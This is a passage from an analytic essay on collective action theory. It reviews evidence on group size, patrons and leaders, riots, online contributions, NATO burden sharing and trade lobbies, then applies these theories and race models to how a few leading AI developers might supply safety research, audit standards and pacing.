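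In the earlier group of four equals, the members left to themselves buy one unit of the good, for a total net benefit of 80. If they split the cost of four units equally, the total net benefit is 200. An entrepreneur who arranged this could keep almost 120 and still leave all four better off.

Olson argued that even an entrepreneur cannot organize a latent group through bargaining. The organizer needs compulsion or private rewards, and so is "above all an innovator with selective incentives". Olson accepted Wagner's point that unorganized voters can win some consideration from politicians, but replied that his theory was about why some groups organize and others do not. He added that the special-interest laws passed in modern democracies show how much organization still matters.

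This reply preserves Olson's account of the individual member but makes the group-size thesis harder to defend. Olson wrote that a large group falls so far short of the best amount of the good, and has so many members, that the gains from organizing it are often enormous. Entrepreneurs will therefore try hard to organize large groups, though many will fail. If a few succeed, size has helped the group by making it more rewarding to organize. We need evidence to know how often this happens, because it can't be deduced from the logic of free riding.

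According to the notes on Wikisum, Hardin distinguished two kinds of political entrepreneur, rising politicians who want to mobilize a new constituency and people outside politics who found an organization partly for private purposes such as ambition. He doubted that either could explain how groups form and thought they better explained why groups continue. He made the same objection to selective incentives. The student who wrote the notes found no reason for this view in Hardin's book and suspected that he was wrong.

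The objection has some merit, because an organization can pay its leader a salary only once it exists, and a constituency can reward a politician only once its members know what they want and whom to thank. But business founders also work for income they do not yet have. Raising capital is harder. A new organization has no record, so perhaps only 4% of people answer its first letters instead of 10%. At that rate, writing to 500,000 people costs $100,000 more than it brings in, on top of the cost of the campaign. An entrepreneur who cannot afford that loss needs someone else to cover it.

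### Who pays at the start

Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, asked associations where their first money had come from. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations that were open to members and concerned with public policy, and received 564 usable replies. He left out trade unions and individual companies. He sorted the associations by their members' occupations into profit-sector groups, which were mostly trade associations; nonprofit groups, which drew on people who worked for governments, schools and similar bodies; and citizen groups, which were open to anyone.

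| Type of group | Had outside financial aid at the start | Share of 1980 revenue from dues | Share of 1980 revenue from outside gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | 34% | 77% | 3% |
| Mixed | 56% | 48% | 19% |
| Nonprofit sector | 60% | 46% | 24% |
| Citizen | 89% | 36% | 43% |

Walker called the people and institutions that gave this money patrons. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68% started with gifts from individuals, 39% with grants from foundations, 23% with help from other associations and 10% with money from government. Individuals took the most risks. They were the only kind of patron providing start-up money to 42% of the groups they ever supported, compared with 13% for government agencies, which mostly waited until a group had proved itself.

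Citizen groups seek to represent very large numbers of people who do not know one another, so by Olson's argument they should have trouble financing themselves. Walker's figures are consistent with this prediction but fit the by-product theory less well, because few citizen groups made up the shortfall by selling services. Only about 15% offered insurance, and insurance commissions and direct services to individuals supplied about 1% of their revenue. Walker found a striking exception in two linked associations of retired people, which grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. He attributed this growth to their medical insurance, tours and discounts.

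The figures in the table probably understate patronage in the profit sector. Many employers pay their staff's dues, and large companies often pay far higher dues than small ones. At the US Chamber of Commerce, annual dues ranged from $100 to more than $75,000.

Walker surveyed only groups that still existed in 1980, so his figures cannot show how much patrons improved a group's chances of survival. If 89% of the citizen groups that failed had also received aid, the aid would have made no difference. Walker warned that citizen groups probably fail sooner than occupational ones, so the apparent boom in new citizen groups after 1960 might partly reflect the disappearance of older ones.

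Other research gives patrons a similar role but suggests that the main patrons have changed over time. Wikisum's *Hansen*, a summary of work on the political economy of group membership, reports that firms and the government subsidized the early producers' groups, the government helped labour, especially during the First World War, and foundations later supported consumer and environmental groups. Tichenor and Harris (2002), in *Organized Interests and American Political Development*, object that theories of group formation rely too heavily on organizations from after the New Deal. Foundations and federal agencies were less prominent before then, so a theory drawn from Walker's period may not fit the many groups of the early twentieth century. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) objects instead that researchers had studied members and patrons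 closely but learned little about what founders did or why.

Patrons also do not fully solve the original puzzle, since somebody must still be willing to pay for a good that others will enjoy. A rich person who cares enough about a cause to finance it alone is a critical mass of one, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. A government agency may instead fund an association of the people it serves because that association will lobby for the agency's budget. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's survey were formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare.

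### Whom leaders serve

An organizer who wants income or votes may still do the members a great deal of good, as a shopkeeper does for customers, but members of a large group cannot easily make a leader do so. In the group of a million, each member pays $9.50 more than the organization needs. Together the members lose $950,000 a year, but anyone who led a revolt would bear the burden of it and recover only $9.50. *Leadership and Its Basis in Problems of Social Coordination* traces leaders' freedom to a related cause, the group's need for someone to coordinate it. A group will put up with a leader who serves its goals less than fully if the alternative is having no leader.

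Evidence about leaders' motives is hard to find and would not settle the matter, because selfish and devoted leaders behave alike when their interests match the members'. Cases in which the interests of leaders, members and patrons diverge are more useful. The Farm Bureau grew during periods when its policies were unpopular with farmers, which suggests that leaders who sell a valuable service have considerable freedom over policy.

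Patrons can be more demanding than members. Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing American campus movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its largest source of income was a series of grants from the car workers' union. As the movement turned towards revolution, the union stopped paying, and the central organization collapsed almost at once. Walker blamed the collapse on the loss of patronage, though factional fighting had already weakened the movement. Members' opinion mattered more in another of his cases, the National Student Association, which nearly broke up in 1967 after students learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had been financing it for years.

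Walker's survey also links patrons' interests to the positions groups take. Of the groups that received government money, 46% wanted more public services and regulation and 23% wanted less. Of those that received none, 21% wanted more and 62% wanted less. Walker concluded that agencies seldom sponsor groups that disagree with them. The same figures would appear if leaders changed their positions to please an agency. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one time, but they could with records of what groups advocated before and after their first grant.

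Leaders' conduct may depend more on how many people can remove them from power than on their character. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, argue that rulers who need the support of only a few people reward them privately, while rulers who need many put more effort into effective public policy. For example, a ruler might spend $1 million either on gifts to essential supporters or on a public good worth $50 to each person. With 100 essential supporters, each would get $10,000 in gifts. With more than 20,000, each would get less than $50, so the public good would be worth more to them.

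The same reasoning applies to an association that depends on a few large payers. When Walker wrote, 91% of the Chamber of Commerce's member firms had fewer than 100 employees, but executives from the large corporations that paid the maximum dues dominated its board. The small firms may still have gotten good value for their dues, since firms of every size may want lower taxes. The Chamber's position on questions that divide large and small firms, such as whether small firms should be exempt from a costly regulation, would be a better test than the makeup of its board.

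## What field evidence shows about group size

Field researchers can seldom change a group's size without changing anything else. A large city differs from a small one in its police, newspapers and politics as well as its population. Nobody knows how many demonstrations or encyclopedia articles would have been best for a group, so Olson's claim that large groups fall further short of the best amount is hard to test. Field evidence is mainly about how much a group provides in total and how much each member gives.

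### Riots and campus protests

Sociologists who studied the protests of the 1960s often found that population size predicted them better than anything else. In a 1970 article, Seymour Spilerman compared 673 American cities to learn why only some had riots by black residents between 1961 and 1968. Once he allowed for the number of black residents and for a difference between the South and the rest of the country, unemployment, income, housing and the form of city government explained almost nothing more. Oliver and Marwell quote his conclusion that "nothing else appears to matter". They also cite Scott and El-Assal (1969), who found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances at American colleges.

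Marwell had suggested a simple explanation in 1970. If a small, fixed proportion of students will demonstrate over a given event, and a demonstration needs some minimum number of people, a larger university is more likely to have enough. Suppose one student in 200 is ready to demonstrate and it takes 20 to hold a demonstration:

| Students | Expected number ready | Chance of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
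| 2,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 50 | Nearly 100% |

This calculation leaves out free riding by assuming that students at every university are equally ready to take part. But adding some free riding would not change the pattern. If only one student in 400 were ready at the university of 10,000, because the others expected someone else to turn up, the chance of a demonstration would still be 87%. That is higher than at the university of 4,000, even though each student would be half as likely to be ready as a student there.

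A correlation between population and protest cannot show whether people in larger groups free ride more. Suppose the number of riots grows as N^β, where N is the population. If β is 1, a city with ten times as many people has ten times as many riots, as one would expect if people behaved the same way everywhere. If β is 0.5, it has about three times as many, so the rate per person is about two-thirds lower. Larger groups do less in total only if β is below zero, and the results for cities and colleges count against that. But each member does less whenever β is below 1, so larger populations can have more protests even if their members free ride more.

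It is also unclear that a city's black population was the relevant interest group. A civil rights law would have benefited black Americans everywhere, so residents of small and large cities belonged to the same group of about 20 million. Some rioters may have wanted no collective good, since looting brings private gains. Riots also often began with an encounter between residents and the police, and a larger population has more such encounters. The campus study is a better test where students protested against their own university's rules, because that university's students were then the group that stood to benefit.

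Oliver and Marwell add that African Americans and women have produced much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics. This counts against the view that large groups fail outright, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the groups had different grievances and the comparison is again between totals.

### Contributions online

Online projects record what each person contributes, so researchers can study individual behaviour directly. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Chinese-language Wikipedia from the mainland. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still use the site, but they had lost a large part of their audience and many fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, compared these unblocked editors' contributions before and after the block and found that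 they fell by 42.8% on average.

Chamberlin's model would have predicted an increase in each remaining member's gift. With the tastes and incomes used earlier, cutting a group from ten members to five raises that gift from 0.91 to 1.67.

Zhang and Zhu attributed the drop to social benefits. They argued that editors enjoy writing for and working with other people, and enjoy it more when the group is larger. As support, they reported that the drop was larger among editors who appeared to value these benefits more.

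The block came from outside the project, so the result does not simply reflect keen editors choosing popular sites. But it reduced the numbers of readers and editors at the same time, and the two may affect contributions for different reasons. The remaining editors may have contributed less because they had fewer articles by mainland editors to correct and extend. This could also explain the larger drop among sociable editors, who probably worked on articles by the colleagues they talked with. Some people may have stopped because they thought the site had no future.

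*Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person* reports a field experiment that avoids the last of these problems. The experiment varied the number of people in the discussion forums of a large online course. On average, people in larger forums posted more. They wrote many more replies and conversational posts but asked no more questions. Most of the increase came from a subset of people who responded strongly to social activity.

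People who ask a question want the answer for themselves, whereas a reply helps the person who asked and anyone else who reads it. The free-rider argument therefore applies to replies, and those are the posts that increased. One reason may be that members of a larger forum see more questions they can answer. In that case, size helped by giving people more opportunities to reply, whether or not they enjoyed having a larger audience.

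These two studies are harder to reconcile with Olson than the protest studies, because contributions per person moved in the same direction as group size. Olson expected social incentives to work mainly in small groups whose members meet. Here strangers seem to have supplied those incentives, and to have supplied more of them in larger groups. Olson could still reply that nearly all Wikipedia readers write none of it. The studies cover people who had already chosen to contribute, so they cannot show whether a typical reader would be more likely to start editing if the readership grew.

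### Burden sharing in NATO

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the theory to NATO, a small group with very unequal members. NATO's purpose was to deter an attack on any member, and adding an ally usually left the others about as safe as before, so they treated the alliance's defence as a collective good. They predicted that larger members would spend a larger share of their income on defence, a version of the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

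To explain why the share should differ, they imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. If both spent the same share of income on defence, another unit of defence would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis but cost either country the same. Big Atlantis would want more defence or Little Atlantis would want less, so equal shares could not last.

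They tested this by ranking 14 members by national income in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The result was statistically significant and held when they allowed for income per person.

With only 14 countries, the correlation depends heavily on a few of them. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7%, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.73. One reason to exclude it under the theory is that Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which served a national aim but did little for its allies. But if the United States and Luxembourg, which ranked first and last in both economy size and share spent, are left out instead, the correlation falls to 0.19.

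The same data show that the allies' defence spending bought more than a collective good. In the simple model used earlier, every member wants the same fraction of all it has to go to the good. The United States spent 9% of its income, or about $51 billion. With the same tastes, West Germany would have wanted about $13 billion of defence in total. American spending already exceeded that, so West Germany would have spent nothing. It actually spent 5.5% of its income, and even Luxembourg spent 1.7%.

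Olson and Zeckhauser recognized that armies also bring benefits that allies do not share. They concluded that mistrust among allies can leave an alliance with larger forces, because members then arm against one another too. They also expected the imbalance in allies' contributions to disappear in wartime or exceptional danger, when a country may maintain its own effort even if its allies are strong. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilized.

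Later tests gave different results for different periods. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* found almost no sign that rich allies carried the burden of poor ones from 1999 to 2009, but found the first evidence of it in 2010. Kim and Sandler's *NATO at 70* (2020) found clear evidence of it for 2011–2017 and suggested that Russian nationalism and terrorism had made defence spending more of a shared benefit.

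After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the smallest countries near Russia relied less on large allies, the opposite of what we would expect if a greater Russian threat made small allies rely on them more. The table compares the highest spenders in Olson and Zeckhauser's data with NATO's estimates for 2026, as summarised in *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research centre. The figures are shares of national income for 1964 and of GDP for 2026.

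| Rank | 1964 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 9.0% | Lithuania, 5.33% |
| 2 | Portugal, 7.7% | Estonia, 5.11% |
| 3 | United Kingdom, 7.0% | Latvia, 4.92% |
| 4 | France, 6.7% | Poland, 4.68% |
| 5 | Turkey, 5.8% | Greece, 3.65% |

A country's size does not predict these figures well. Slovenia, also a small country, has the lowest, at 1.61%. Distance from Russia explains them better, and Greece has long armed itself against Turkey, another ally.

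Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, studied an earlier shock, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. They compared each ally with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that stood in for it. Allies that bordered Russia or Ukraine raised their spending more than their controls did, and the other allies did not cut theirs.

The first result fits Olson and Zeckhauser, who wrote that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more and will then carry more of the burden. The second is harder to explain by free riding, because the frontier states' extra spending should have let the others spend less. The danger may have been great enough for Olson and Zeckhauser's wartime exception to apply. But anyone who uses that exception needs a way to measure danger in advance, or the theory can fit any pattern of spending.

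Researchers can also look for free riding by measuring how an ally's spending changes when the others spend more. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) does this for 27 allies with data up to 2021. In its longest series, which begins in 1975, a 1% rise in everyone else's spending leads an ally to cut its own by about 0.016% at first. Over 15 years the cumulative cut is between 0.21% and 0.31%, depending on the period analysed. This is evidence of free riding, but much less than theory predicts. In a group of 27 equal members who each want half of everything they have to go to the shared good, the same 1% rise would make a member cut its contribution by 13%.

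Free riding within NATO also varies by type of military spending. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) found the most free riding on equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. One possible reason is that allies can benefit from one another's aircraft and missiles, while much of what a country spends on soldiers goes to its own citizens as pay and pensions.

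The most recent increases followed a 2025 agreement at The Hague, where allies promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% going to core defence and up to 1.5% to related projects such as protecting infrastructure. According to NATO (2026), European members and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, when their spending rose by nearly 20% in real terms. ICDS puts their share of the alliance's total at 42.7% in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021.

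This does not show that a promise can overcome free riding, because the threat from Russia also grew and the United States pressed its allies harder. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American defence secretary announced a review of US forces in Europe and tied some US payments to NATO to allies' spending. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large ally could not credibly threaten to abandon a small one. If European governments now believe they could lose American protection by not paying, the free-rider argument applies less to that protection. Compliance is also uneven. Spain obtained an exemption from the target, and Czechia, Slovenia and Albania missed even the old 2% target in 2025, according to revised figures.

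This work shows how unequal members divide a burden within one group. It tests Olson's account of who contributes but not his group-size thesis, because none of it compares a small alliance with a large one.

### Industry lobbies

Economists have often tested the thesis on trade protection, because tariffs differ between industries and governments publish them. If small groups lobby better, concentrated industries, in which a few firms make most of the sales, should get more protection. In *Pressure Groups and the Pattern of Tariffs*, Jonathan Pincus (1975) found that more concentrated industries tended to obtain higher duties in the American tariff of 1824. Later studies of concentration have reached conflicting results, according to Potters and Sloof's (1996) survey of empirical research on interest groups.

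One problem is that concentration depends on both the number of firms and how unequal they are in size. A common measure, the share of sales that goes to the four largest firms, is 40% in an industry of ten equal firms. It is also 40% in an industry of 20 firms where the leader has 29% of sales and the other 19 divide the rest equally. If winning a tariff costs a fifth of what it is worth to the industry, no firm in the first industry would pay for it alone, but the leader in the second would. The larger group is therefore the privileged one, even though both industries have the same concentration figure.

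Matilde Bombardini (2008), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, examined inequality among firms directly. In her model a firm pays a fixed cost to lobby, so only the larger firms do. Suppose the cost is $100,000 and a firm gains 0.1% of its sales by lobbying. In an industry of 20 firms with sales of $50 million each, a firm would gain only $50,000, so none lobbies. If the same total sales are instead split so that one firm has $290 million and the other 19 divide the remaining $710 million, the large firm would gain $290,000, so it lobbies.

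Bombardini found in American data that larger firms were more likely to make political contributions, and that industries whose firms varied more in size lobbied more and received more protection. This supports the view, shared by Olson, Hardin, and Oliver and Marwell, that inequality helps collective action. But an industry may have a few very large firms because of its technology or its exposure to imports, either of which could also affect its tariffs.

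In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) used records of American lobbying expenditure and found that firms in concentrated industries with distinctive products tended to lobby separately, while firms in more competitive industries were more likely to work through a trade association. A firm in a concentrated industry can gain a good deal from protection for its own product alone. Some of the lobbying that looks like successful collective action by a small group may therefore be individual firms pursuing something close to a private good.

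Farm policy fits Olson's thesis well, but the cost of subsidies could also explain the pattern. Governments in poor countries, where farmers are a large share of the population, have often taxed agriculture, while governments in rich countries, where farmers are few, usually subsidize it. Anderson and Hayami (1986), in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Protection*, traced this change within Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as they industrialized. Fewer farmers may find it easier to organize, but they are also cheaper to subsidize. Giving each farmer $1,000 costs everyone else $1,500 a head if farmers are 60% of the population, but $53 if they are 5%. Opposition to the subsidy would therefore weaken as farmers' share of the population fell, even if they organized no better than before.

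### Sorting the evidence by jointness and inequality

Nearly all these groups sought goods with considerable jointness, but wood from village forests is a more rival good. Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied 28 forest councils in the Indian Himalaya that needed to pay for guards. Medium-sized villages did better than small or large ones. Small villages have few households to share the cost of a guard, while large ones have more trouble controlling their members.

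The table lists the cases in rough order of jointness. The ratings for jointness and inequality are approximate because few of the researchers measured either.

| Case | Jointness of the good | Inequality among members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wikipedia | Almost complete | Very high, since few readers edit | Editors gave less each when the group shrank |
| Course forums | High | High | People gave more each in larger forums |
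| Campus protest | High for changes to university rules | Probably high, but unmeasured | More protest at larger universities |
| Trade protection | High for the cost of lobbying | Varies between industries | Mixed for concentration, positive for inequality |
| NATO | High for deterrence, lower for defence of a border | Very high | Larger members paid more in some periods, threatened ones in others |
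| Village forests | Low | Unmeasured | Middling villages did best |

The order of the cases fits the critics' theory fairly well. Group size has a positive effect where the good is most joint, and large groups have trouble where it is most rival. Inequality has an effect in the expected direction in the one case where a researcher measured it separately. NATO fits if deterrence was the main good it provided in 1964 and the defence of particular borders is a larger part of what it provides now, but showing this would require evidence other than the spending figures.

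Six cases are too few to establish the pattern, and only one of them involves a clearly rival good. Jointness alone also cannot explain the online results, because Chamberlin's model predicts that each person gives less in a larger group even when the good is fully joint. To explain why people gave more, a model must include a benefit from contributing that grows with the number of other people present, such as an audience or more chances to be useful. Neither Olson's model nor Chamberlin's includes such a benefit.

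## What each theory predicts for a few leading AI developers

About five companies train the most capable AI models. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts four at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta had joined them by October 2026, according to *Edition 15* of an AI newsletter (Patience, 2026).

The first two are very close. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave both a model score of 174 in late November. Companies also have unreleased models, so one of the two could still be some weeks ahead. Developers of open models, which other companies can run themselves, are behind the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

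Nearly everyone would benefit from safer AI, so the interest group is far larger than the five developers, who are just the members best placed to supply it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and is worth $10 trillion to the world. By Olson's condition, a developer that received more than a ten-thousandth of the benefit would gain by paying for the measure alone. This could be true whether the developer had four rivals or forty, unless the rivals reduced its share.

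### The goods that developers could supply

AI safety covers several collective goods, and the theories disagree about some of them more than others. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) separate cases where individual and collective interests mostly converge, such as agreeing on common platforms, from cases where they diverge, such as a dangerous race. They also ask whether a good is excludable or rivalrous, and whether it depends on one actor or several. They complain that most writing on AI and collective action is poorly grounded in the relevant social science.

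*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts safety goods by how contributions combine, using the same types as Hirshleifer. It classes shared assessment standards as an aggregate-effort good, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good, and a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a best-shot good. The paper is mainly about states. For companies, four goods are worth separating.

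**Published safety research** has high jointness, since a test for dangerous behaviour costs the same to invent however many companies use it. The total amount of research matters when findings accumulate, and the best single contribution matters when one discovery solves the problem. However, publishing can help competitors. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research on how models work internally may also make them more capable. Testing protocols carry less of this risk than reliability work, which also tends to improve performance, so companies should be more willing to publish the protocols.

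**Incident reports**, which describe how a system misbehaved, are also useful to every reader. But a company can't leave the reporting to others, because their reports cover different incidents and outsiders may not know about its own. It may still stay silent, since the company that reports bears the embarrassment and legal risk.

**Common audit standards** become more useful as more developers adopt them, because customers and regulators can then compare companies. The production function probably accelerates, with the first adopter paying a lot for little benefit. By contrast, auditors can withhold a certificate for passing an audit, which makes it excludable. De Neufville (2021) notes in a summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. If the certificate won customers,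 it would be a selective incentive.

**Pacing** means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The frontier advances as fast as the fastest developer, so any developer that refuses to slow down can undo the others' restraint. In this respect pacing is a weakest-link good. But a developer that keeps racing may win the customers and the lead that the others give up, whereas people who neglect their stretch of a city wall gain nothing from their neighbours' work.

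### The predictions

The table applies each theory to the four goods. "Rivalry critics" are Chamberlin, McGuire and Hardin.

| Good | Olson | Rivalry critics | Oliver and Marwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | The developer with the most at stake supplies some, but too little; the shortfall grows with each new developer | More developers produce more in total, though each produces less | A few keen and rich developers supply most of it; a newcomer helps if it is one of them |
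| Incident reports | Five developers can notice who stays silent; reporting weakens as numbers grow | A new developer does not make reports less useful to the others | One or two developers must bear the early cost before others follow |
| Common audit standards | Five can agree cheaply, and one absentee does little harm | A larger group does at least as well | A critical mass of early adopters starts it, then it spreads |
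| Pacing | Any developer can hold out; uncertain with five, likely to fail with many | Harder with more developers, because they compete for the same customers | Works only if the critical mass includes every developer near the frontier |

These predictions, and the comparisons below between pacing and Olson's exclusive goods and between AI developers and a critical mass, are inferences from the theories. None of the theorists discussed AI companies in the works described earlier. Blomquist and colleagues do cite Olson, and they apply his idea of a privileged group to states. They suggest that a great power might enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else, although acting alone could also intensify a race.

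### Why pacing invites holdouts

Having few developers makes it easier to notice when one breaks an agreement. If one of five releases a much stronger model ahead of schedule, the other four lose customers and know why. The five therefore resemble Olson's intermediate group, where members react to one another and his theory does not predict whether they will cooperate. But a company can train a model for months before releasing it, so its rivals may discover a broken promise only after the company has benefited. Auditors with access to the company could shorten that delay.

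Martin says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Olson's price-fixing firms were in a similar position, because a firm that stayed out could take the sales the others gave up. Likewise, if four developers slow down, the fifth gains more by racing than it would if all five raced. Because the four need the fifth to agree, it can ask for an exemption or a later start.

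The comparison is imperfect, because a price-fixing agreement raises profits at the customers' expense, while a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone. Also, even a new firm that obeys the price-fixing agreement reduces what the others can sell. A new AI developer that keeps to the agreed pace may take some customers, but it doesn't use up anyone's safety.

Adding a developer can therefore help research and harm pacing. Suppose each developer independently has a 30% chance of making and publishing some important safety discovery, and a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed pace. The chances that at least one makes the discovery and that all keep the agreement are:

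| Developers | At least one publishes the discovery, 1 − 0.7^n | All keep to the pace, 0.9^n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 66% |
| 5 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |

The predictions in the first column are too optimistic if developers wait for one another to do the research. Those in the second column are too pessimistic if developers can monitor and penalize one another, and too optimistic if one defection provokes the next.

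### How far a leader can slow the frontier alone

Suppose the leader would reach some level of capability today and the next developer would reach it four weeks later. If the leader pauses for six weeks and nobody else changes plans, the second developer gets there first, after four weeks. In general, the delay is the shorter of the pause and the lead:

delay = min(pause, lead)

A three-week pause would delay the frontier by three weeks and leave the leader one week ahead. A six-week pause would delay it by only four weeks and leave the leader two weeks behind, so the last two weeks would add no extra time for safety work.

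The result changes if others join. Let a third developer be nine weeks behind the leader. The delay is then the smallest figure obtained by adding each developer's pause to its distance behind the leader:

| Who pauses | Delay from a six-week pause | Delay from a twelve-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Leader and second | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| All three | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

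Two developers are a critical mass for the shorter pause, but the longer one needs all three. The number of developers who have to cooperate therefore depends on how long they want to pause as well as on how many exist. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a pause by every American developer would be too short unless Chinese developers joined.

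The example also assumes that a pause stops all progress, but a company that postpones one training run can continue its other research. Lifland estimates that postponing a run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones, might cause a longer delay. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

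A leader may also pause out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm exceeds the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In a pattern the paper calls pacing, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. This resembles Olson's exploitation of the great by the small, because the leader bears the cost of waiting while both firms become safer. Pacing also shows why a leader might not pause for longer than its lead lasts. Under some conditions, however, both firms always race.

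### Models of the race

The older models mostly concern how careful competing developers will be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

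Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The team also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this figure is 1 or more. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level wherever full safety is out of reach. The results also depend on what the teams know and how much capability matters. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas:

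| What each team knows | Two teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | Five teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | Five teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, as Olson would expect. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

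Their finding about information qualifies the advantage of a small group whose members can watch one another. In the last two columns, teams that know one another's capabilities run the greatest risk, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But the teams in this model make no agreements. Knowing whether a rival has kept a promise makes the promise easier to trust, even though knowing how strong the rival is may encourage racing. An audit could show whether a developer has kept its promise without revealing much about its capabilities.

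Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider when cooperation could work. They treat a race to cut safety as a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all systems be safer, yet each gains by moving faster. They adapt their definition of a collective action problem from the social theorist Jon Elster and quote Heckathorn, whose work on games Oliver and Marwell had reviewed. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, and companies may still compete in everything else.

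They list five conditions that favour cooperation, which fit into one inequality. Let p be a company's estimate of the chance that the others will cooperate. It gains a if everyone cooperates and loses b if it cooperates alone. It gains d if it alone defects, and loses h if everyone defects. The company cooperates if

pa − (1 − p)b > pd − (1 − p)h

The five conditions that favor cooperation are high trust (p), a large shared gain (a), little exposure if others defect (b), little advantage from defecting (d) and a large shared loss (h). With a at 10, b at 8, d at 12 and h at 6, the company defects however much it trusts the others. If an agreement with penalties cuts d to 8, the company cooperates whenever p is above 50%. The agreement turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a critical mass of trusted developers could help to start cooperation.

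Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products costly to the firms that sell them. They also acknowledged that the first company in a market often gains no lasting advantage, and that the race would be weaker in that case.

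Several models from 2026 again focus on the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

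*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago news article about the paper, describes the race as a "classic collective-action problem". The model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. That would make a lone pause more effective than the pause-and-lead formula implies, provided rivals believe the commitment. Chamberlin's model implies the reverse, that people give less when others give more.

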